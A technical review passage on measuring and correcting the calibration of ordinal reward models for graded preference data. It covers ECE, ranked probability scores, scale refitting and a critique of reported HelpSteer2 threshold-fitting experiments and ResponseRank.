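The held-out set should consist of whole prompts, because two pairs for the same prompt often share a response, and the model may have memorised that response's reward during training. Khorasani and colleagues kept all records for a prompt together when they divided HelpSteer3 into 19,816 prompts for training, 2,476 for development and 2,476 for a final test. An ordinal reward model needs separate development and test sets because labels used to choose λ or correct the probabilities will make the result look better than it is if they are also used for the final test.

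*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain reward models are, includes every pair in both orders, with the label reversed in the swapped copy. Many preference datasets list the preferred response first. Without the swapped copies, the first response would win every comparison in such a dataset, and even a calibrated model would look underconfident. In an ordinal model, the swapped copy has reward difference −s and label −z. If the thresholds are symmetric, the results for ζ_(−k) mirror those for ζ_k, so the six thresholds of a HelpSteer model need only three diagrams.

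If the thresholds are asymmetric, the developer should test the model only with the responses in the order that annotators saw, because copies with the order swapped can't show an effect of position.

If the held-out data exclude ties, the developer has to divide the probabilities of the other levels by 1 − P(z = 0). In the running example, this raises the probability of a positive label from 62% to 77%. Without the correction, a calibrated model would again look underconfident.

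### Reliability diagrams

A reliability diagram plots observed frequencies against predicted probabilities, and an ordinal model needs one for each threshold. Predictions are continuous, so two pairs almost never get the same prediction, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) points out. The usual solution is to group the predictions into bins and plot the share of labels above the threshold in each bin against the bin's average prediction.

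A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Overconfidence makes the curve flatter than the diagonal in the middle, with observed shares higher than predicted on the left and lower than predicted on the right. Underconfidence gives an S-shaped curve. If just one threshold is too high, the whole curve for that threshold lies above the diagonal, while the curves for the other thresholds stay close to the diagonal.

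The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises a diagram as the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |observed share in bin m − average prediction in bin m|,

where n_m is the number of pairs in bin m and n is the total.

ECE depends on the choice of bins. With binary labels and every pair included in both orders, a single bin always gives an ECE of zero, because the average prediction and the observed share are both 50%. With many small bins, chance raises the ECE even if the model is perfectly calibrated. For example, if such a model's predictions for 448 pairs, the size of the HelpSteer2 test set, are spread evenly over ten bins and each pair is counted once, chance alone gives an ECE of about 0.05.

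The expected calibration error (ECE) also depends on which value represents the predictions in each bin. *Classifier Calibration* gives an example with four predictions of 0, one of which turns out positive, and four predictions of 1, three of which do. With two bins, the ECE is 0.25 if we use the average prediction in each bin. It is zero if we use the bin centres, 0.25 and 0.75, because they match the proportions of positives.

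A small sample can reveal severe miscalibration. With 500 simulated predictions and ten bins, *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) obtains a diagram with roughly the same shape as the true curve. Other methods avoid choosing bins. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) criticises ad hoc binning, using diagrams of the same rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins as an illustration. It instead fits the best curve that never falls as the prediction rises. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (2020) keeps a running total of the differences between outcomes and predictions, in order of the prediction, so a steep stretch of the plot indicates miscalibration.

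Any diagram a developer uses should show how far the curve could stray by chance. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes a band that contains 90% of the curves we would expect from a calibrated model. A developer can check ECE in a similar way by repeatedly drawing artificial labels from the model's own probabilities, calculating the ECE each time, and seeing whether the ECE on the real labels is unusually high.

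### Log loss and the ranked probability score

ECE measures only calibration, so a calibrated model scores perfectly even if it can't tell pairs apart. Log loss (the average negative log-likelihood of the held-out labels) and the ranked probability score also measure how well the model tells them apart.

The ranked probability score (RPS) adds up a squared error for each threshold:

RPS = Σ (P(label below ζ_k) − o_k)²,

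where o_k is 1 if the label is below ζ_k and 0 otherwise. At s = 1 in the original running example, the score is 0.25 for a label of +1, 1.13 for −1 and 2.04 for −2. Lower is better.

*Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) recommends the ranked probability score (RPS) over log loss and the Brier score (a squared error on the probabilities of the separate levels), because log loss and the Brier score ignore the order of the levels. Suppose the label is +1. One forecast splits its probability equally between +1 and +2, and another splits it equally between +1 and −2. Both have a log loss of 0.69, but the RPS is 0.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second.

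The true probabilities give the best expected score on both measures, so both can detect a wrong scale. Doubling the rewards and thresholds in the running example raises the expected log loss from 1.45 to 1.74 and the expected RPS from 0.63 to 0.68. Log loss rises more mainly because the doubled model gives −2 a probability of only 0.2%, while 4.7% of the labels are −2. A few mistaken labels also affect log loss more than the RPS, because the RPS can't exceed the number of thresholds.

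All these results need confidence intervals. Khorasani and colleagues obtained intervals for a HelpSteer3 analysis by resampling prompts with replacement 5,000 times and repeating the calculation each time. Resampling whole prompts keeps related pairs together, along with their swapped copies, which add no independent evidence.

### Testing the scale with one number

The most direct test of the learned scale is to fit one positive number, a, to held-out labels while keeping the rewards and thresholds fixed. The probability of a label below ζ_k becomes

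σ(a(ζ_k − s)),

and the best a gives the lowest log loss. A value near 1 supports the learned scale, a value below 1 indicates overconfidence, and a value above 1 indicates underconfidence.

In the doubled example, the log-odds at the four thresholds are −6, −3, −1 and 2. With enough labels, the test gives a = 0.5, which turns them into −3, −1.5, −0.5 and 1. These are the true values, so the probabilities in the table become correct at every threshold.

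The same calculation on training labels can show whether a network has separated them, but testing calibration requires new labels, because a large reward scale fits memorised labels better.

The test needs far fewer labels than a detailed diagram because it estimates only one number. If all 448 held-out pairs were like the one in the running example, the 95% interval for a would extend about 10% on either side of the estimate. With as many pairs in a ten-bin diagram, the observed share in a bin near 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

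The developer corrects the model by multiplying all rewards and thresholds by a. For binary predictions, this is temperature scaling with temperature 1/a. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied temperature scaling to language models that judge which of two responses is better. It reduced ECE from 0.129 to 0.083 for Gemma-2-9B and from 0.210 to 0.153 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The remaining error for Qwen suggests that a wrong scale caused only part of its miscalibration.

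### Refitting the slope and thresholds

Multiplying the rewards and thresholds by a single factor can't fix a mismatch between them. Suppose the thresholds in the running example are correct, but the model's reward differences are twice too large. Setting a = 0.5 corrects the reward differences but also halves the thresholds. For two equally good responses, the predicted probability of a tie falls from the correct 24% to 12%.

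A more flexible correction replaces the probability of a label below ζ_k with

σ(θ_k − bs),

where b is a new slope for the reward difference and the θ_k are new thresholds. In this example, b = 0.5 and unchanged thresholds give the right probabilities. A slope below 1 with little change in the thresholds can also result from memorisation, because reward differences on new prompts then contain more error than those on the training data. If an L2 penalty has pulled the outer thresholds in too far, the refit can move them back out. Fitting only a would have to compromise between thresholds that need different changes.

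The developer can check whether the extra flexibility helps by comparing how well the two corrections fit. With symmetric thresholds and K = 3, the flexible version has three more parameters. If a single factor is enough and the pairs are independent, the flexible version lowers the total log loss by more than 3.9 in only about 5% of large samples, so a larger drop is evidence of a mismatch.

Afsharrad and colleagues refitted only the thresholds to compare joint training with adding thresholds to a finished reward model. Neither the single factor nor the flexible correction can fix the ranking of responses. Raters who use the scale differently may also need their own corrections, like the slope and offset that Raj fits for each rater.

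### Why repeated labels help

With one label per pair, we can check calibration only across groups of pairs. Suppose a model predicts a probability of 0.7 that the first response is preferred in each of 100 pairs, and the labels favour the first response in 70 of them. Annotators might be split 70 to 30 on every pair, or they might all prefer the first response in 70 pairs and the second in the other 30. The model is calibrated in both cases, but in the second it fails to distinguish the pairs where everyone prefers the first response from those where everyone prefers the second.

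A second independent label would distinguish the two cases, because two annotators would agree on 58% of the pairs in the first case and on all of them in the second.

Li and colleagues collected ten labels for each of 1,000 test prompts and measured the squared difference between the predicted probability of a preference and the share of labels expressing it. Squared error and ECE ranked two Gemma-2-9B judges differently. The judge trained by reinforcement learning had a lower squared error than the temperature-scaled one (0.076 compared with 0.084) but a slightly higher ECE (0.088 compared with 0.083). Even perfect predictions would have some squared error, because ten labels give a rough estimate of the true share. At a true share of 70%, this sampling error adds 0.021 on average. The labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted with randomly chosen personas, so the experiment doesn't show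 how well the judges predict disagreement among people.

A model calibrated for labels that combine several votes, such as the averaged HelpSteer labels, may be overconfident about individual annotators' votes. For example, if each annotator independently prefers the first response with probability 0.7, the majority of three will prefer it with probability 0.78.

Careless annotators distort the labels in the other direction. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models carelessness as flipping a coin on some pairs. If annotators do this 20% of the time, a preference that 90% of people hold appears in 82% of labels, and one that 99% hold appears in 89%. Carelessness reduces the log-odds by 31% in the first case and 54% in the second, so no single a can account for both. We might also not want a reward model to reproduce the coin flips, in which case calibration against the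 labels is the wrong target unless the developer can estimate how many labels are careless.

### Do stronger grades predict agreement?

In their HelpSteer3 test, Khorasani and colleagues counted a held-out vote only if the other annotators all favoured the same response. Agreement rose from 96.35% for weak preferences to 100% for strong ones, a difference of 3.65 percentage points (95% interval 2.98 to 4.32). In the training portion, which had 57,566 usable votes, the difference was 4.20 points.

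Strength therefore helps predict agreement, but the result doesn't show that the levels are equally spaced. Agreement was also 100% when the others' average strength was between 1.5 and 2.5, so the test can't distinguish moderate from strong preferences. It also doesn't test calibration, as Khorasani and colleagues note, because a grade of 2 is not a predicted probability.

The vote counts also make disagreement look rarer than it was. A vote is counted only if the other two annotators agree with each other, so a unanimous pair of responses contributes three votes, while a pair split two to one contributes only the dissenting vote. The totals are consistent with 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones, so about 4.8% of pairs had a dissenter, although only 1.6% of the counted votes disagreed.

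All the disagreements were in the lowest group. This would happen if the dataset's makers had removed pairs whose votes differed by more than two points, because a vote of −1 could then appear alongside two votes of +1 but never alongside a +2. If so, the 100% figures partly reflect the cleaning of the data, and repeating the analysis on the original votes would show how much.

### Measurements on other reward models

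Some recent studies measure the calibration of reward models, but for predictions other than graded preferences. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) tests models that rate one response at a time, giving a probability to each score from 1 to 9. It measures calibration on RewardBench by grouping the scores into bad, normal and good and comparing them with labels verified by GPT-4o and people. The expected calibration error was 26.7% for the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 10.6% for the ordinal reward model, and 5.2% for a version also trained on bad, normal and good labels.

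That last version was trained on the same three categories that the test used, which may explain part of its advantage. It chose the better response in RewardBench less often, 88.9% of the time compared with 91.3%. We also can't tell from these results whether the models can predict strength of preference, since two good responses may be about equal or clearly different.

*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty on binary preferences, including groups of reward models and a Bayesian final layer, and found ECE mostly below 0.10 on RewardBench. The smaller models usually gave probabilities near 0.5, but were slightly overconfident when they gave more extreme ones. These results may be better than usual for reward models, because the researchers first excluded settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data.

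Thies and colleagues tested whether reward models could identify the best of four responses in RewardBench 2. They calculated the probability that each response was the best as exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four, where r is the response's reward. Models with better calibration tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions.

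The formula assumes that every model's rewards are in units where the noise scale is 1. If the four rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the formula gives the first response a probability of 48%. Doubling the rewards raises this to 71% without changing the ranking. Some models may therefore have scored badly only because of their scale. Fitting a separate scale factor a for each model on other data before comparing them would show how much miscalibration remains.

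## Does learning thresholds jointly predict strength better than fitting them afterwards?

In an experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, a reward model trained jointly with its thresholds predicted strength of preference much better than models whose thresholds were fitted after training. But the thresholds fitted afterwards did worse than a rule that always predicts a tie, so the experiment doesn't show how well a sound post-hoc fit would work.

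### The experiment on HelpSteer2

Afsharrad and colleagues trained four versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 8,677 HelpSteer2 pairs for five epochs. One learned symmetric thresholds along with its rewards. The other three used hand-set constants as margins, as multipliers (Scaled BT), or as soft labels of the kind Liu and colleagues propose. Afsharrad and colleagues then froze these three models and fitted six thresholds to their reward differences on the same training pairs by minimizing the negative log-likelihood of the ordered logit. The table shows the results on 448 other pairs.

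| Model | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels | Mean error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% | 1.06 |
| Margin BT, thresholds afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% | 1.73 |
| Scaled BT, thresholds afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% | 2.67 |

With 448 pairs, chance could move the 29.7% by about 4 percentage points in either direction, which is too small to explain the gap. On the training pairs, joint training predicted the exact strength 60.2% of the time, and the best post-hoc fit did so 29.2% of the time.

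Afsharrad and colleagues also report about 55% exact accuracy and 85% accuracy within one level for a jointly trained model on HelpSteer3 validation data. These figures can't be compared with the 16.1% and 48.7% in the table because they come from a different dataset and a longer run of eight epochs. The results also include no post-hoc fits for comparison.

### What simple rules would score

Wang and colleagues report that about 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2 are ties and 33% are "slightly better" in one direction or the other. The standard deviation they give implies that roughly 28% are "better" and 17% are "much better". We can use these shares to calculate how well rules without thresholds would score.

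| Rule | Exact | Within one level | Within two levels | Mean error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict a tie | 22% | 55% | 83% | 1.40 |
| Pick one of the seven levels at random | 14% | 40% | 63% | 2.14 |
| Always predict "slightly better", with the right direction for 80% of untied pairs | 27% | 71% | 91% | 1.15 |

Always predicting a tie beats all three post-hoc fits on every measure. Two of the fits have a larger mean error than random guessing.

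The last rule scores nearly as high as the jointly trained model. It uses no information about strength, only a ranking that is right 80% of the time, equally often for weak and strong preferences. Most of the joint model's score on the test pairs could therefore come from ranking the responses correctly. To measure how well the joint model predicts strength, a developer could check whether, among the pairs it ranks correctly, it predicts higher levels for the stronger preferences.

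The last rule can also be applied to a frozen reward model by setting the two inner thresholds very close to zero and the others very far out. If a frozen model ranked only 75% of untied pairs correctly, the rule would still give 25% exact accuracy and a mean error of 1.23. So the frozen rewards probably contained more information than the fitted thresholds captured.

### What may have gone wrong in the post-hoc fits

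The fits adjusted only the thresholds and kept the noise scale at 1, so they couldn't correct a frozen reward whose scale was too large. This probably affects the margin and scaled models, because their losses don't limit the reward scale on separable data.

For example, suppose the true reward differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the noise scale is 1, and one threshold lies at 2. About 22% of labels are then above the threshold. If a frozen model returns differences ten times as large, the threshold should be at 20 and the noise scale should be 10. If we fit only the threshold and keep the noise scale at 1, the threshold ends up at 15.3, because the average predicted probability has to match the 22%. About 6% of pairs lie between 15.3 and 20 and get too high a level. The predicted probabilities are much further off. For a pair at 30, the fitted probability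 of a label above the threshold is nearly 100%, when the true probability is 73%.

A wrong scale can therefore make the predicted probabilities badly wrong while changing relatively few predicted levels, so it doesn't easily explain why the fits did worse than a constant prediction.

Afsharrad and colleagues describe the reward difference in the post-hoc fit as the winner's reward minus the loser's, but let the labels run from −3 to 3. Taken literally, if the second response is much better and the model ranks the pair correctly, the label would be −3 but the reward difference would be positive, so the fit would treat the correct ranking as a serious mistake. They may mean the first response's reward minus the second's.

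The results for Scaled BT give some reason for suspicion, because the model predicted a tie or the wrong direction for at least 44% of the untied test pairs, which is poor for a model that scored 0.757 on RewardBench. This lower bound follows from the size of its errors. For an untied pair, a prediction in the right direction can be off by at most two levels, but 56% of the model's predictions were off by three or more, and only about 21% of the test pairs were ties.

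The order of responses in the test pairs matters for the joint model too. With signed labels in the original order, the joint model clearly beats the best constant prediction. If the preferred response always came first, no label would be negative, and always predicting "slightly better" would beat the joint model on all four measures. That prediction would be exactly right 33% of the time and within one level 83% of the time.

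The optimiser may also have stopped too soon. It ran for 100 epochs with a learning rate of 0.01. If each epoch was a single update with a method such as Adam, each threshold parameter could move by only about 1 in total, which would be far too little for a model whose reward differences reach 10 or 20.

Finally, the thresholds were fitted to pairs that the frozen networks had been trained on. If a network has memorised some of these pairs, their reward differences are larger than those of similar new pairs, and the fitted thresholds are too far from zero. Mean error rose from 0.99 on the training pairs to 2.18 on the test pairs for the margin model, and from 1.32 to 2.67 for Scaled BT. It rose only from 1.61 to 1.73 for the soft-label model, whose loss sets finite target differences.

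### A fairer baseline

A fairer post-hoc fit would estimate a slope for the reward difference as well as the thresholds. With seven levels and symmetric thresholds, this fit has four parameters, so a few hundred labels would give a reasonable fit. The labels should come from pairs that the reward model wasn't trained on. *WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on people's interactions with chatbots, takes this approach for binary comparisons. It fits two parameters inside the sigmoid on half of a benchmark and measures calibration on the other half.

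The joint model should get the same refit, since its own scale may be wrong. Comparing log loss as well as accuracy would then show whether the joint model's rewards carry more information about strength.

A developer could also test the post-hoc procedure by freezing the jointly trained model, discarding its thresholds and fitting new ones by the original procedure. If exact accuracy stayed near 29.7%, the procedure would be sound, and the other models' low scores would come from their rewards. A drop to 15% would mean that the procedure was causing the low scores.

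Joint training may well keep an advantage in a fairer test. Ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't push the reward differences of tied pairs towards zero, and the scaled loss ignores ties because it multiplies them by 0. The margin loss sets no upper limit on the reward difference for a "slightly better" pair. A network trained on the ordinal loss learns to space its reward differences by grade, and fitting four numbers afterwards can't add this spacing to a network that hasn't learned it. The size of the advantage is unknown.

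### Are the ranking errors really less severe?

Afsharrad and colleagues also claim that their model's mistakes on RewardBench are 87% less severe than those of an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. When their model ranks a pair incorrectly, the average margin is 0.501 reward units, compared with 3.827 for the Bradley-Terry model.

However, only the ordinal model had a penalty that restrained its scale. Dividing all the Bradley-Terry model's rewards by 7.6 would reduce its average wrong margin to 0.50 without changing which mistakes it makes. Its largest wrong margin would fall from about 20 to 2.6, almost the same as the ordinal model's maximum of about 2.5. Both figures thus differ between the models by nearly the same factor, as they would if the models differed only in scale.

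Whether the ordinal model's mistakes are milder depends on how large each model's margins usually are, and Afsharrad and colleagues don't report those averages. Suppose the ordinal model's average margin over all pairs, right or wrong, is 2, so that its typical mistake is a quarter of its average margin. If the Bradley-Terry model's average margin is 15.3, its typical mistake is also a quarter of its average, and neither model's mistakes are milder. If that average is instead 7.7, its typical mistake is half its average, and the ordinal model's mistakes are milder.

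*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) removes differences in scale in a similar way. It multiplies one model's rewards by a constant so that both models have the same average absolute margin on a set of calibration prompts, then compares the models on other prompts. Fitting each model's scale to held-out labels would also remove these differences.

Another option is to rank the pairs by the size of their margin and count the mistakes among, say, the top half. If the ordinal model's mistakes are mostly in close calls, few of them will be in that half. Rescaling doesn't affect the count because it leaves the order of the margins unchanged.

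A developer could also convert margins into probabilities with isotonic regression, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as fitting a step function that never falls as the reward rises. The result doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards. The guide warns that the right conversion may differ between coding questions and creative writing.

The ordinal model also made fewer mistakes, 282 instead of 433, and differences in scale can't explain this. But 282 mistakes is hard to reconcile with the scores for the same kind of model in the main results. RewardBench has 358 chat pairs, 456 hard chat pairs, 740 safety pairs and 1,431 reasoning pairs. The reported scores of 0.941, 0.728, 0.897 and 0.804 in these categories imply at least almost 400 mistakes. This minimum assumes that all the reasoning mistakes are in mathematics, where each pair has more weight in the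 score. The error analysis may have used a different checkpoint.

### Results on RewardBench and RM-Bench

The main benchmark results cover three base models and two training sets. The table compares the symmetric ordinal model, trained with the negative log-likelihood, against the best of the margin, scaled and soft-label models in each setting.

| Base model, training set | RewardBench, ordinal | RewardBench, best other | RM-Bench, ordinal | RM-Bench, best other |
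|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 0.843 | 0.802 | 0.651 | 0.657 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 0.779 | 0.800 | 0.647 | 0.630 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 0.768 | 0.807 | 0.637 | 0.627 |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 0.807 | 0.805 | 0.676 | 0.673 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 0.749 | 0.756 | 0.601 | 0.620 |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 0.764 | 0.730 | 0.615 | 0.609 |

The ordinal model leads in three of the six settings on RewardBench and four of the six on RM-Bench. These counts compare it with the best competitor in each setting, which is somewhat unfair because a developer has to choose one method in advance. Averaged over the six settings, the ordinal model beats Scaled BT, the strongest single alternative on RewardBench, by about 1.8 percentage points, and Margin BT, the strongest on RM-Bench, by about 1.0.

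All these results come from one random seed, and other runs in the same study suggest that single results can be misleading. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved the labels of 75% of the training pairs by one level, the model scored 0.726 on reasoning. When they moved all of them, it scored 0.881, well above the 0.804 it scored with the original labels, and worse labels are unlikely to have caused that improvement.

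The ranking of the hand-set methods also varies between studies. For Llama on HelpSteer2, the margin model beat Scaled BT by 4.5 points on RewardBench. Wang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and training data without ties, and found that Scaled BT beat the margin model by 1.2 points. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings raised both scores, to 93.7 and 93.0, so the starting point mattered about as much as the choice of loss.

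*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* leaves RewardBench out of one of its overall averages because of known data contamination: some models may have been trained on benchmark material. Contamination probably matters less when comparing methods that start from the same base model.

The symmetric version beat the asymmetric one in five of the six settings on each benchmark. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that human preferences are symmetric. The asymmetric version could also have done worse because it has more thresholds to estimate and can fit accidental differences between first and second responses.

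### ResponseRank

A reward model can also learn from preference strength without thresholds. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts several comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward model to reproduce that order. The order can be based on stated grades, agreement among annotators, or the time an annotator took to decide. These signals only have to be comparable within a group, such as one annotator's answers.

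The method gives each comparison a score s, the preferred response's reward minus the other's, and adds an artificial item with score 0 at the bottom of the ranking. The probability that a comparison comes first is exp(s) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the items. The same formula then applies to the remaining items. For two comparisons with scores of 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order, with the artificial item last, is 0.665 × 0.731, or 0.49. If the second comparison is stronger according to the signal, the required order has a probability of only 0.22, so training pushes the scores towards that order. With just one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

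ResponseRank doesn't solve the problem of scale. If every score is positive and the order is correct, multiplying the rewards by a number above 1 raises the probability of the ranking, just as it does for separable data in an ordinal model.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, where four people judged each pair and marked their preference as "slight" or "clear". They trained each version with 30 random seeds. Using annotator agreement as the signal improved accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the Bradley-Terry model, and matched its performance with about 30% fewer pairs. Using the stated strength improved accuracy by only 0.6 points, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.414). Response time worked poorly as a signal.

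This is mild evidence that stated grades, which ordinal reward models learn from, may not help much. But MultiPref has only two grades, and agreement draws on four people's judgements while a stated grade comes from one. The averaged HelpSteer labels combine stated grades with agreement, since a label of 3 requires several annotators to have chosen strong grades. *When Less Is More* (2025) argues that binary feedback can outperform graded feedback for the related task of recovering a ranking from paired comparisons.

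Across the 30 seeds, a difference of 0.6 points with p = 0.414 implies that the gap between two individual runs has a standard deviation of about 4 points. RewardBench 2 is a different benchmark from RewardBench, but if runs vary about as much on both, the ordinal model's 4.1-point lead for Llama on HelpSteer2 could easily be due to chance.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose measuring how well a model learns strength with the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between absolute differences in true reward and in predicted reward over random pairs of items. Multiplying the predicted rewards by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change it. In simulations with known rewards, ResponseRank scored higher on this measure than the Bradley-Terry model. True rewards aren't available for human preferences, but a developer could correlate the size of a model's reward differences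 with the average strength that annotators reported. The developer could then compare joint and ordinary training without fitting any thresholds.

### Repeating the comparison

No one seems to have independently replicated the joint-training result yet. Afsharrad and colleagues promise to release their code, configuration files and model checkpoints upon publication. Kaufmann and colleagues have released the code for ResponseRank, but it contains no thresholds to test. With the checkpoints from Afsharrad and colleagues, someone could repeat the post-hoc comparison without training new reward models. They would only need to compute the frozen models' reward differences, check that the signs match the labels, and refit the thresholds with a free slope.
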